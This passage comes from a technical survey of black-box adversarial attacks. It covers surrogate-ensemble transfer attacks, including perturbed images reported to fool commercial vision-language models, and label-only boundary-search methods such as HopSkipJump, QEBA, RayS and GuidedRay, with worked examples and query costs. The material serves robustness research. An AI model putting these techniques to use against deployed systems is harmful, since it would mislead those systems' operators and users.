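where $p_i(y^*\mid x')$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the desired label and the weights $c_i$ add up to 1. The team used equal weights. The general form also penalises the distance from the original image, but they set that penalty to zero and controlled the size of the change through the step size.

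| | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: images the target still labels correctly | 5–39% | 0–6% |
| Untargeted: average change, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 22.5–23.8 | 17.2–17.8 |
| Targeted: images that get the desired label | 0–4% | 11–46% |
| Targeted: average change, on the same scale | 22.9–23.6 | 29.7–31.1 |

The untargeted result is clearer evidence that using more surrogates helps, because attacks on four surrogates did better than attacks on one while making smaller changes. Targeted attacks also did better with four surrogates, but they made larger changes. The larger changes probably don't explain the gain, since they did not help the attacks on a single surrogate.

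In a simple model, averaging helps because the parts of the gradients that differ between networks partly cancel. Suppose that each network's gradient is the sum of a part common to all the networks and a part of its own, and that the individual parts are unrelated. If the gradients of any two networks have a cosine of 0.25, the average of four has a cosine of 0.38 with the gradient of a fifth, and the length that the perturbation needs falls from 4 to about 2.6. Adding more surrogates can't bring the length below 2, because averaging doesn't enlarge the common part.

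The same study tried the perturbed images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and model the team did not know. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the original picture, compared with 76% of those made on four networks. The share with labels close to the target label rose from 2% to 18%. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so the team had to judge by eye which labels were close.

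### Steps, architecture and data

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* gives a more recent comparison. Its untargeted test used 1,000 photographs, an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets included three other convolutional networks and four transformer-based ones. The review's own averages count the surrogate as one of the targets, which inflates them, so the averages below leave it out:

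| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Three convolutional targets | Four transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

I-FGSM is PGD started from the original image. With ten steps, it succeeded twice as often as FGSM on the surrogate but less often on all seven targets. The later steps follow features of the surrogate that the targets don't share, so success on the surrogate is a poor basis for choosing the number of steps. Momentum reduces this overfitting to the surrogate by adding a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one.

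MEF looks for regions where the surrogate's loss stays high even after small shifts of the image, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly altered versions of the image and the surrogate. Both need more computation per image, and the review recommends that papers report how much. They are a better choice than plain PGD for a tester who has one surrogate and enough time to run them.

Adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 transferred about twice as well to convolutional networks as to transformers, except with the two strongest attacks. Papernot and colleagues saw a similar effect on digits with $\epsilon=0.4$, where surrogates with convolutional layers fooled their convolutional target 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 54% for surrogates without them. They describe the effect of architecture as limited, and it did shrink at larger perturbations, but at $\epsilon=0.4$ it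 was large enough that it could change the outcome of a test.

A surrogate that resembles the target more closely doesn't always produce more effective attacks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, perturbations made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those made on two larger ResNets.

A tester who doesn't know the target's architecture can attack several surrogates together. With MI-FGSM, using four convolutional surrogates instead of one raised the success rate on the transformers in the review from 22.8% to 54.4%. Another attack, DRA, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. It reached 82.0% on the same transformers with a single ResNet-50.

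The copy can be trained on different data from the target, as long as the task is the same. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, report that perturbations often transfer between networks with different training sets. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the transfer rate can range from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the networks and the dataset.

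Results vary more when the surrogate is also trained for a different task from the target. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used four ImageNet networks to attack classifiers for other kinds of images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The basic version of the attack left a bird classifier with 29% accuracy and a house-number classifier with 86%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure transfer alone, but ImageNet contains many birds, which makes its networks more natural surrogates for a bird classifier.

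#### Targets trained to resist

Every attack in the table above except OPS made one adversarially trained network (one trained on perturbed images) give a wrong label 40% to 48% of the time. Much of that may be ordinary error, because the review counts every wrong label as a success, including any the network would have given to the original photograph, and even the weak I-FGSM scored 39.7%. OPS reached 60.9% and DRA 70.8%, so attacks can transfer to this network.

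Targeted attacks succeed less often. L2T, the targeted attack with the highest average success rate, reached 42% to 94% on the seven undefended targets but less than 3% on four of the five defences. OPS reached 36% to 49% on those four.

The protection a target gets from its own training also depends on perturbation size. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on FGSM perturbations of 0.15 and another on perturbations of 0.3, then attacked both through surrogates with $\epsilon=0.3$. The attack succeeded on 38.54% of digits against the first classifier and 1.31% against the second. Computing FGSM directly on the first classifier succeeded on only 10.12%, which suggests that the defence was distorting the gradients, an effect known as gradient masking.

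### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. An image encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a language model uses the embedding to write the answer. Several recent attacks use surrogates from CLIP, a family of public models trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To make a model describe a photograph of a dog as a ship, the tester perturbs the photograph until the surrogate's embedding of it resembles that of a ship.

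A tester can also use such a model as an ordinary classifier. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) shows models CIFAR-10 pictures and instructs them to reply with only the name of a category. Its surrogate is the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, which two of the targets, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, also contain. For those two, the attacker has close to white-box access to the part of the model that processes the picture. The study also includes models with different encoders, such as Kimi-VL and InternVL3, and commercial models such as GPT-5.4.

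*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on multimodal agents, gives a rough idea of how much a shared encoder matters. Its perturbations succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on the related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Against GPT-4o, attacks using one of two surrogates succeeded 13% and 16% of the time, and attacks using both succeeded 41% of the time. Adding a third surrogate raised this only to 43%, and a fourth to 45%, which fits the levelling off predicted by the simple model of averaging. The paper rounds these figures and presents them as supplementary evidence.

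More recent commercial models resist the same attacks to very different degrees. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compared its own method, PRAF-Attack, with an earlier one called M-Attack. A targeted attack counted as a success if its similarity score reached 0.8:

| Target | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
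| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

GPT-5.4 was much harder to fool than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.7 was slightly easier to fool than Claude 4.6, so newer models are not always more robust. M-Attack used three CLIP surrogates, while PRAF-Attack used five, two of them from outside CLIP. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method rather than the extra surrogates.

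*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports the highest success rates on current models. Its attack, IAU-FOA, was tested on each model with 1,000 pairs of images, one to perturb and one to imitate. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier attack on average, MPCAttack, reached 45.2% on the same pairs. The gain over the stronger of two earlier attacks ranged from 7.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 5 to 30.7 on GPT-5.6 Luna, where success rose from 25.0% to 55.7%. An advantage on one company's models may therefore not carry over to another's.

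Reusing the same pairs makes comparisons within a study fair. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) does this on a larger scale, using the same 1,000 pairs for eight attacks and 15 targets. Comparing rates across studies is riskier because a free-text answer can be partly right, and researchers have to decide how similar it must be to count as a match.

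*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tests an untargeted attack, which aims to make a model's caption stop matching the picture. The paper averages the success rate over 41 similarity thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, so its results depend less on the choice of any one threshold. Correcting for features peculiar to the surrogate, a public model called ALBEF, raised success on Claude 3.5 by 15 percentage points, to 67.71%, and on GPT-4o by about 9 points, to 67.46%. Both targets are now old, and an untargeted attack is easier than making a model describe a chosen picture.

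## Searching for the decision boundary with labels alone

A decision-based attack needs no surrogate, because the tester searches on the target itself. Each query tells the tester only whether the attack has succeeded:

$$\phi(x')=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the target gives } x' \text{ a wrong label}\\ -1 & \text{if it gives } x' \text{ the original label}\end{cases}$$

In a targeted attack, $\phi$ is +1 only for the label the tester wants and −1 for every other label. The tester tries to find the input closest to the original $x$ for which $\phi=+1$.

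Close to $x$, almost every reply is −1 whichever way the tester moves, so the replies don't show which directions are good. The search therefore starts far away, at an input that already has a wrong label, and works back towards $x$. Any yes-or-no test can define $\phi$, so the same search applies to an agent that picks one of a few actions. An agent that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, has no labels, so it has no ready-made boundary.

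A small example shows how several of these methods work. Let the input be two numbers, with the original at (0, 0) and the decision boundary along the line $3x_1+4x_2=5$. The target gives a wrong label wherever $3x_1+4x_2$ exceeds 5. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), at distance 1. The attacker doesn't know this and starts the search at (5, 0).

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, a random walk that stays among inputs the model misclassifies. Let $D$ be the walk's current L2 distance from the original input.

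1. Find a starting point. For an untargeted attack, the tester generates images of random noise until the target gives one a wrong label. For a targeted attack, any image that already has the desired label will do.
2. Take a random step sideways. The attack draws a random number for every pixel, scales this noise to a length of $aD$, where $a$ is a small fraction, and adds it to the current image. It then moves the result back onto the sphere of radius $D$ around the original, so the distance stays the same.
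3. Query the target. If the original label has returned, discard the step and draw another.
4. Move inwards by a small fraction $b$ of the distance, to $(1-b)D$, and query again. Keep the new point if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous point.
5. Adjust $a$ and $b$ according to how often recent steps succeeded, and return to step 2.

In the two-number example, the sphere is a circle. Suppose the walk is at (1.67, 0), on the boundary, and takes a sideways step of 0.5 along the circle. If it goes up, it reaches (1.59, 0.49), where $3x_1+4x_2$ is 6.75 and the label is still wrong. Moving inwards by a tenth then cuts the distance from 1.67 to 1.50 and the sum to 6.07. The label is still wrong there, so the attack keeps the point. If the walk goes down instead, it reaches (1.59, −0.49), where the sum is 2.81 and the label is correct again, so the attack discards the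 step.

The attack adjusts $a$ according to how often its random sideways steps succeed. Where the boundary is flat over the length of a step, a sideways step from a point on it has about an even chance of landing on either side. A success rate of about 50% therefore indicates that the steps are short enough for the boundary to look flat, and the attack lengthens them to explore faster. If far fewer than half succeed, the boundary probably curves within the length of a step, and the attack shortens them.

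The attack adjusts $b$ in the same way, lowering it when too few inward steps succeed and raising it when many do. How far the walk can move inwards depends on the angle at which the boundary meets the line to the original. After the upward step in the example, the walk could have moved inwards by 26% before crossing the boundary. At (0.6, 0.8) the circle only touches the boundary, so every sideways step lands on the original's side and no inward step is possible. Near such a point $b$ shrinks towards zero, and the attack stops.

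With enough queries, the Boundary Attack finds perturbations about as small as those from white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues measured perturbation size as the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack reached $5.6\times10^{-6}$, compared with $5.8\times10^{-6}$ for DeepFool and $7.5\times10^{-6}$ for the Carlini and Wagner attack, both white-box methods. On ResNet-50, its distance was between theirs.

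The same study tested the attack on defensive distillation, which trains a network to give probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. FGSM failed on the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still found perturbations. Their L2 norms were about 8% larger than on the undefended network for digits and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10. Distillation may have added a little robustness on CIFAR-10, but far less than the failure of FGSM suggested.

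The walk is wasteful because its steps are random, and in a space with thousands of dimensions very little of a random step points in a useful direction. A discarded step also takes a query, and the attack uses the result only to adjust its step sizes.

### HopSkipJump: estimating the normal

Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use information from failed steps too. At any point on the boundary, the normal is the direction that leads most directly into the wrong-label region. It is also the direction of the gradient of the target's score for the wrong label minus its score for the original label. Each round finds a point on the boundary, estimates the normal there, and takes a step along it.

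#### Binary search

The attack first finds the boundary on the straight line between the current point and the original. It queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. From (5, 0), the first four queries go to 2.5, 1.25, 1.875 and 1.5625 on the horizontal axis. The model returns a wrong label at 2.5 and 1.875 and the original label at 1.25 and 1.5625, so the boundary lies between 1.5625 and 1.875. Further queries close in on (1.67, 0). The search always ends on the wrong-label side, so the attack has a working perturbation whenever it stops.

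#### Random probes

At the boundary point $x_t$, the attack draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and queries the target a tiny step $\mu$ along each. The simplest estimate of the normal is the average of these directions, with the sign reversed for each probe that returns to the original label:

$$\hat n=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\mu u_b)\,u_b$$

Suppose the probes at (1.67, 0) go right, up, left and down. The first two keep the wrong label and the last two don't, so the sum is

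$$(1,0)+(0,1)-(-1,0)-(0,-1)=(2,2)$$

This points up and to the right at 45°. The true normal, (0.6, 0.8), points at 53°, so the estimate from four labels is off by about 8°.

The attack's actual formula subtracts the average reply $\bar\phi$:

$$\hat n=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x_t+\mu u_b)-\bar\phi\big)u_b$$

The correction matters because binary search stops slightly short of the boundary, so more probes have the wrong label than the right one. In the extreme case where every probe has the wrong label, the corrected formula returns zero. The simple formula instead returns the average of random directions, which looks like an estimate but contains no information.

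The binary search must be precise enough for the size of the probes. In $d$ dimensions, a random probe of length $\mu$ typically moves only $\mu/\sqrt d$ towards or away from the boundary, so the point must be at least that close for the probes' labels to differ. Chen and colleagues satisfy this condition by setting $\mu$ to $1/d$ of the distance from the original and stopping the binary search when the remaining interval is $1/d^{3/2}$ of the line.

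For an 84 × 84 frame at distance 10 from the original, each probe changes a typical pixel by about 0.000017, less than 1/200 of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. A target that accepts only 8-bit files would round most of each probe away, so the tester would need larger probes and would get a cruder estimate.

#### The step along the normal

The attack now moves from the boundary point along the estimated normal, deeper into the wrong-label region, and runs a new binary search towards the original. Moving away from the boundary looks like a step backwards, but it changes the line along which the next search runs. With unit steps along the true normal, the example gives:

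| Round | After the step along the normal | After the binary search | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 0), before any step | (1.67, 0) | 1.67 |
| 1 | (2.27, 0.80) | (1.13, 0.40) | 1.20 |
| 2 | (1.73, 1.20) | (0.87, 0.60) | 1.05 |

Each position has a part along the normal and a part parallel to the boundary, and the distance falls because each round halves the parallel part. Every point on this boundary has a normal part of 1. The first boundary point also has a parallel part of 1.33, which adds unnecessary distance. A unit step raises the normal part from 1 to 2, and the binary search then halves both parts to get back to the boundary. The normal part returns to 1 each time, while the parallel part falls to 0.67 after one round and 0.33 after two.

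The four-probe estimate would have done nearly as well as the true normal, with a distance of 1.24 after the first round instead of 1.20.

In round $t$, HopSkipJump first tries a step of the current distance divided by $\sqrt t$, rather than a unit step, and halves it until the label is wrong. With the true normal, this gives distances of 1.12 and 1.04 in the example. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt t$, because later rounds need a better estimate of the normal. For the L-infinity norm, the attack steps along the signs of the estimate. It then limits how much each pixel can differ from the original and tightens that limit by binary search, instead of searching along the straight line to the original.

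The attack stops making progress when the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. A step along the normal then stays on the same line, so the binary search returns to the same point. Chen and colleagues prove that the attack converges to such a point if it uses the true gradient and the boundary is smooth enough. They don't prove that this is the boundary point closest to the original input.

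### Probing fewer dimensions

A hundred probes give a poor estimate of the normal in a photograph. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *QEBA*, derive the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient for very small probes in perpendicular directions:

$$\mathbb E[\cos]=c\,\rho\sqrt{\frac Bn}$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions from which the attack draws its probes, $\rho$ is the length of the gradient's projection onto those dimensions divided by the gradient's full length, and $c$ is a constant between 0.64 and 1. HopSkipJump draws from all dimensions, so $\rho=1$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, 100 probes give a cosine of only about 0.02, though this is about eight times the typical cosine of a random direction.

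QEBA runs HopSkipJump but draws the probes from a smaller subspace. Reducing $n$ by a factor of 16 multiplies the square root by 4. If the subspace contains half of the gradient's length, the cosine only doubles, to about 0.04. Li and colleagues report a cosine of around 0.06 in this case, more than their own formula allows. The choice of subspace is essential because a random one would contain only about a quarter of the gradient's length, which would cancel the gain.

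The attack has three ways to choose the subspace:

- QEBA-S draws a small random image and enlarges it smoothly, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.
- QEBA-F draws only slow variations in brightness and colour, the low frequencies that image compression also preserves.
- QEBA-I collects gradients from other networks, for which the tester has the weights, and finds the directions in which those gradients vary most. This brings back the need for a surrogate, although not for one trained on the same data as the target.

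Other attacks avoid estimating the normal. SurFree tests directions chosen by geometry, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. CGBA looks for the boundary along a semicircle in a two-dimensional slice of the input space.

### Searching over directions

Another line of attacks turns the problem around and searches for the best direction in which to leave the original. For any direction $v$, the distance to the boundary is

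$$f(v)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\phi\Big(x+\lambda\frac{v}{\|v\|}\Big)=+1\Big\}$$

In the example, $f$ is 1.67 for the direction (1, 0), 1 for the direction (0.6, 0.8), and infinite for any direction that points away from the boundary. The target returns only labels, but the tester can use them to measure $f$ by binary search, which gives the attack a number to minimise.

OPT, the first attack of this kind, measures $f$ for $v$ and for a slightly different direction $v+hu$, and uses the difference to estimate a gradient. Each measurement takes a full binary search. Sign-OPT needs only one query to find out whether the new direction is better. It reads the label at the old distance $f(v)$ along $v+hu$. If the label is wrong, the boundary along the new direction is at least as close. For example, tilting the direction (1, 0) upwards by 10° and keeping the distance at 1.67 gives $3x_1+4x_2=6.08$.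 The label there is wrong, and the distance to the boundary is lower in the new direction, at 1.37.

This is the same kind of query as a sideways step in the Boundary Attack, but Sign-OPT uses both answers. It adds up the trial directions, with a plus sign for those that increase the distance and a minus sign for those that reduce it, and moves $v$ against the sum.

#### Looking ahead with momentum

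ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, adds momentum to this search. It tracks two directions, the current one $v_t$ and a second one $m_t$ that accumulates past updates. Each round has three steps:

1. Mix the two directions to get a point further along the path: $\tilde v_t=(1-\alpha_t)v_t+\alpha_t m_t$.
2. Test $q$ random directions at $\tilde v_t$ by Sign-OPT's one-query method and combine them into a single direction $s$. Measure by finite differences how steeply $f$ changes along $s$. This gives a gradient estimate $g_1$.
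3. Update both directions, using a rescaled estimate $g_2$ for the momentum:

$$v_{t+1}=\tilde v_t-\frac{1}{\hat L}g_1\qquad\qquad m_{t+1}=m_t-\frac{\zeta_t}{\alpha_t}g_2$$

The constants $\hat L$, $\zeta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ set the step lengths. The rescaling is needed because $g_1$ captures only the part of the gradient along $s$, which is on average a fraction $\big(\tfrac2\pi(q-1)+1\big)/d$ of the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 random directions, this fraction is about 4%, so $g_2$ is 24 times $g_1$. Each estimate $g_2$ is very noisy but right on average, and the momentum adds up many of them.

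The paper proves that an idealised version of the attack converges faster than Sign-OPT. After $T$ rounds, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ instead of $(\ln T)/T$. The proof assumes that $f$ is convex, meaning that its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. That assumption fails even for the flat boundary in the example. The directions (10, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have distances of 1.67 and 1, which average 1.33, but their midpoint (5.3, 0.4) has a distance of 1.52. The theorem may explain why momentum helps, but the evidence for the attack comes from its experiments.

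Those experiments are mixed for untargeted attacks. The table gives the mean L2 perturbation for 1,000 ImageNet images with the same budget of 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin Transformer, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin Transformer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 27.53 | 25.27 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 24.02 | 12.99 |
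| ARS-OPT in a smaller subspace | 3.92 | 3.99 | 15.37 | 8.31 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 7.02 | 18.00 | 16.52 |

Momentum made the untargeted attack on Inception-v4 slightly worse but helped in the other three cases. Drawing the random directions from a smaller subspace, as QEBA does, helped in all four cases and helped more than momentum in three of them.

A hybrid version, PARS-OPT, adds directions from surrogates to the random ones. It finds a surrogate's boundary along the current direction and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there with respect to the direction, because $f$ comes from a binary search and can't be differentiated directly. Up to sign, this gradient has the same direction as the gradient of $f$ on the surrogate. The attack then measures how much $f$ changes on the target along the suggested direction, so a suggestion that has no effect on the target receives almost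 no weight. With two surrogates, the untargeted perturbations fell to 3.05 on Inception-v4 and 3.23 on the Swin Transformer.

#### Flipping signs: RayS and ADBA

For the L-infinity norm, the best perturbations often move every pixel by the full amount allowed. RayS therefore considers only directions made of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value. It starts with all +1s, which brightens the whole image, and measures the smallest radius $r$ at which the label becomes wrong. It then flips the signs one block at a time and keeps a flip if the radius shrinks. It starts with large blocks and halves their size at each stage.

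Suppose an input has four numbers, with the original at zero and the boundary at $4x_1+3x_2-x_3-2x_4=3$. Moving all four up by $r$ changes the left side by $4r$, so the starting radius is 0.75. Flipping the signs of the first two moves lowers the left side, so the label never changes. Flipping the last two instead raises the left side to $10r$ and cuts the radius to 0.3, the smallest possible. Two trials were enough because the weights with the same sign were next to each other. If the signs had alternated, RayS would have needed to flip smaller blocks.

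ADBA follows the same pattern of blocks but uses fewer queries to measure the distance to the boundary, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. It tests two neighbouring flips at a time, both at the current radius. If only one gives a wrong label, ADBA keeps that one, and if neither does, it keeps the old direction. If both do, it reduces the radius step by step until only one still gives a wrong label, and keeps that one. ADBA never locates the boundary exactly, because it only has to determine which direction is better.

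### Better starting points

Most of these methods concentrate on improving a direction and take little care over the first one. The same paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, from January 2026, compares the usual choices on ResNet-50. The distances are averages, measured to the boundary along each starting direction:

| Starting direction | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| All +1s, as in RayS | 0.518 | 147.8 |
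| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 |
| A random image of another class | 0.362 | 55.2 |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 49.7 |
| Alternating runs of +1s and −1s | 0.108 | 39.3 |
| Random coloured squares | 0.091 | 35.1 |
| Noise matched to the image's frequencies | 0.078 | 28.9 |

The last row shows the starting direction of DPAttack, the paper's own attack. To build it, DPAttack divides the image into small blocks and breaks each into patterns of different frequencies, as JPEG compression does. It measures how much the strength of each frequency varies from block to block, generates random noise with the same variation, and keeps only the sign of the noise at each pixel. Creating this direction takes no queries, although DPAttack uses some to choose the block size and measure the distance.

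The paper justifies the method by a correlation between how much each frequency varies in clean images and how sensitive networks are to it. For a vision transformer, the correlation is between 0.81 and 0.93 in all three colour channels. For ResNet-50, it is above 0.9 in the two colour-difference channels but only 0.03 in brightness, the channel that affects the networks most. Coloured squares and alternating runs also come close to the best result without using frequency statistics. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from changing neighbouring pixels in the same direction, and less from matching frequencies.

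DPAttack then improves the direction by flipping signs, treating each unbroken run of equal signs as a single unit so that the flips follow the pattern the noise created. With 8 × 8 blocks, a photograph of about 150,000 values has around 11,000 runs, so there are far fewer units to test. RayS and ADBA instead cut the image into equal blocks, which can split a patch of equal signs or join two patches whose opposite effects cancel. DPAttack also stores a flip that succeeded alone and compares it with later candidates.

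The proofs of DPAttack's advantage assume that the true gradient's signs form coherent patches. The paper's measurements cast doubt on this assumption, because among the largest 2% of gradient components, runs of equal sign are only about one pixel long in convolutional networks and two in transformers. The paper's direct comparison over 1,000 ImageNet images is more convincing. From the same starting direction, the search moved towards the true gradient's signs faster when DPAttack used runs than when it used equal blocks.

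#### Targeted attacks

The starting direction matters more in a targeted attack, because most directions never reach the desired label. A tester can take an image $x_a$ that has this label and use the signs of $x_a-x$ as the direction. But taking signs discards how much each pixel differs, so the line no longer passes through $x_a$ and may miss the target region.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often a search direction reaches the desired label. They took 5,000 images from each dataset and checked 200 radii along each direction. On CIFAR-10, 39% of the directions made from an image with the desired label reached that label. On ImageNet, 10% did, compared with 0.5% of directions made from other images.

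GuidedRay, published in September 2026, tries many such directions and tests each with one query. To get a direction, it applies random noise, rotation, cropping or a colour change to the reference image and takes the signs of its difference from the original. It then moves every pixel of the original up or down according to its sign, all by the root-mean-square difference between the two images. If the target returns the desired label, GuidedRay finds the direction's radius by binary search and continues with RayS. Otherwise it discards the direction, even though another radius might have worked. If every direction fails, it uses the direction made up of all +1s.

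The random changes are meant to make the directions vary. In a test on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 very similar directions with sets of 200 very different ones. Individual directions succeeded about equally often in both kinds of set (38% and 40% of the time), but at least one direction succeeded in 98% of the varied sets, compared with 73% of the similar sets. Nearly identical directions tend to fail together, so testing more of them adds little.

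On ImageNet, with a budget of 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images. HopSkipJump, the best of the five attacks compared with it, succeeded on 35.5%. RayS never succeeded, but it had no reference image to start from, so its result mainly confirms how hard it is to find a targeted direction without one. Using 30 reference images instead of one raised GuidedRay's success rate to 77.4%. All these tests allowed each pixel to change by up to a fifth of the brightness range, which is easy to see. When the limit was 0.03 of that range, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images on two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist perturbations.

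### Local minima

Even a good direction can lead to a part of the boundary that isn't the closest to the original. Suppose the target in the two-number example also gives a wrong label wherever $x_1$ is below −3. A search that starts at (−5, 0) reaches the boundary at (−3, 0). The normal there points directly away from the original, so each step of HopSkipJump leads back to the same point. The attack ends at a distance of 3, although there is a boundary at distance 1 on the other side. The Boundary Attack also gets stuck there unless a sideways step is long enough to reach the other region.

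Real images have several local minima, but these don't always differ much in quality. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended in two different perturbations of similar size. Chen and colleagues are more concerned about targeted attacks, which they start from an arbitrary image of the desired class. They warn that this can trap HopSkipJump in a bad local minimum. For an untargeted attack, they instead mix random noise into the original image, a little more at a time, until the label changes.

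The simplest precaution is to run the search from several starting points and keep the smallest perturbation it finds. If the results vary widely, even the smallest may be well above the true minimum.

### Unreliable labels

All these methods assume the target always gives the same input the same label. A target may instead add random noise to its inputs or choose at random among several networks. The labels then vary most near the boundary, where the attacks send most of their queries.

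Binary search is especially sensitive to chance errors in the labels, because it never goes back to the half of the line it has ruled out. In the example, the first query goes to (2.5, 0), where the label should be wrong. If the target returns the original label by chance, the search continues between 2.5 and 5, finds only wrong labels, and ends at 2.5 instead of 1.67. Random probes around that point then all have the same label and give no information about the boundary's normal. The opposite error is worse. If the second query, at (1.25, 0), returns a wrong label by chance, the search ends at 1.25 and reports success, although the target normally gives that input its original label.

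Wrong labels do less harm to the estimate of the normal, because it averages over many labels. If a fraction $p$ of the labels are flipped at random, the average estimate keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of $1-2p$. To make up for this, the attack needs about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many probes, which is 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are flipped and 25 times as many if 40% are.

A tester can repeat each important query and take the majority label. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the target derives its randomness from the input, because it then makes the same mistake every time. When the labels vary, the tester should query the final input many times and report how often it receives the wrong label.

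## What boundary search costs in queries

Brendel and colleagues counted the passes through ResNet-50 that several attacks needed, averaged over 20 images. A forward pass computes the network's output for one input, so it counts as one query. A backward pass computes a gradient, which a black-box tester can't do on the target. Among the white-box attacks, DeepFool used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and the Carlini and Wagner attack used 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack, an early boundary search, used 1.2 million forward passes.

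The Boundary Attack's query count is for a run that continues until the perturbation stops shrinking. A tester who only wants a change that people can't see can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the search started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, but the network still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

Many of the later queries refine differences too small to store in an 8-bit image file. The final perturbations on ResNet-50 had a typical size of 0.0003 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 1, about a twelfth of the smallest step in such a file.

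### How far the cost has fallen

Later attacks find much smaller perturbations with the same number of queries. Xu and colleagues compared several on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v4 as the target. After 2,000 queries, the mean L2 perturbation was 44.5 for HopSkipJump, 38.5 for SurFree and 16.5 for QEBA. After 10,000 queries, the figures were 11.7, 13.8 and 3.7, so SurFree beat HopSkipJump only on small budgets. QEBA, which probes fewer dimensions, found smaller perturbations in 4,000 queries than HopSkipJump did in 10,000. PARS-OPT, which uses surrogate models as well as queries, reached 9.9 after 2,000 queries with two surrogates.

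A query count means little without a limit on the size of the perturbation. In their survey *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues credit SurFree with creating an adversarial example in 500 queries or fewer. Xu and colleagues count a perturbation as a success if its L2 norm is below 16.4 for these photographs, a typical change of about 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. SurFree's average perturbation was still more than twice that limit after 2,000 queries.

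Attacks that search over signs have also improved. The DPAttack study by Liu and colleagues tested them on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. To fool the network on about half of the photographs, RayS needed a budget of 200 queries per image, ADBA needed 100, and DPAttack needed 50.

The table gives success rates from three studies. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because they share a target, goal, perturbation limit and budgets. Set A comes from Liu and colleagues, sets B and C from Yuan and colleagues, and set D from Xu and colleagues.

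| Set | Attack | Dataset, target and goal | Norm and limit | Query budgets | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, ResNet-50, untargeted | L-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 20.5% / 21.0% |
| A | RayS | same | same | same | 89.5% / 100% |
| A | ADBA | same | same | same | 93.5% / 100% |
| A | DPAttack | same | same | same | 97.5% / 100% |
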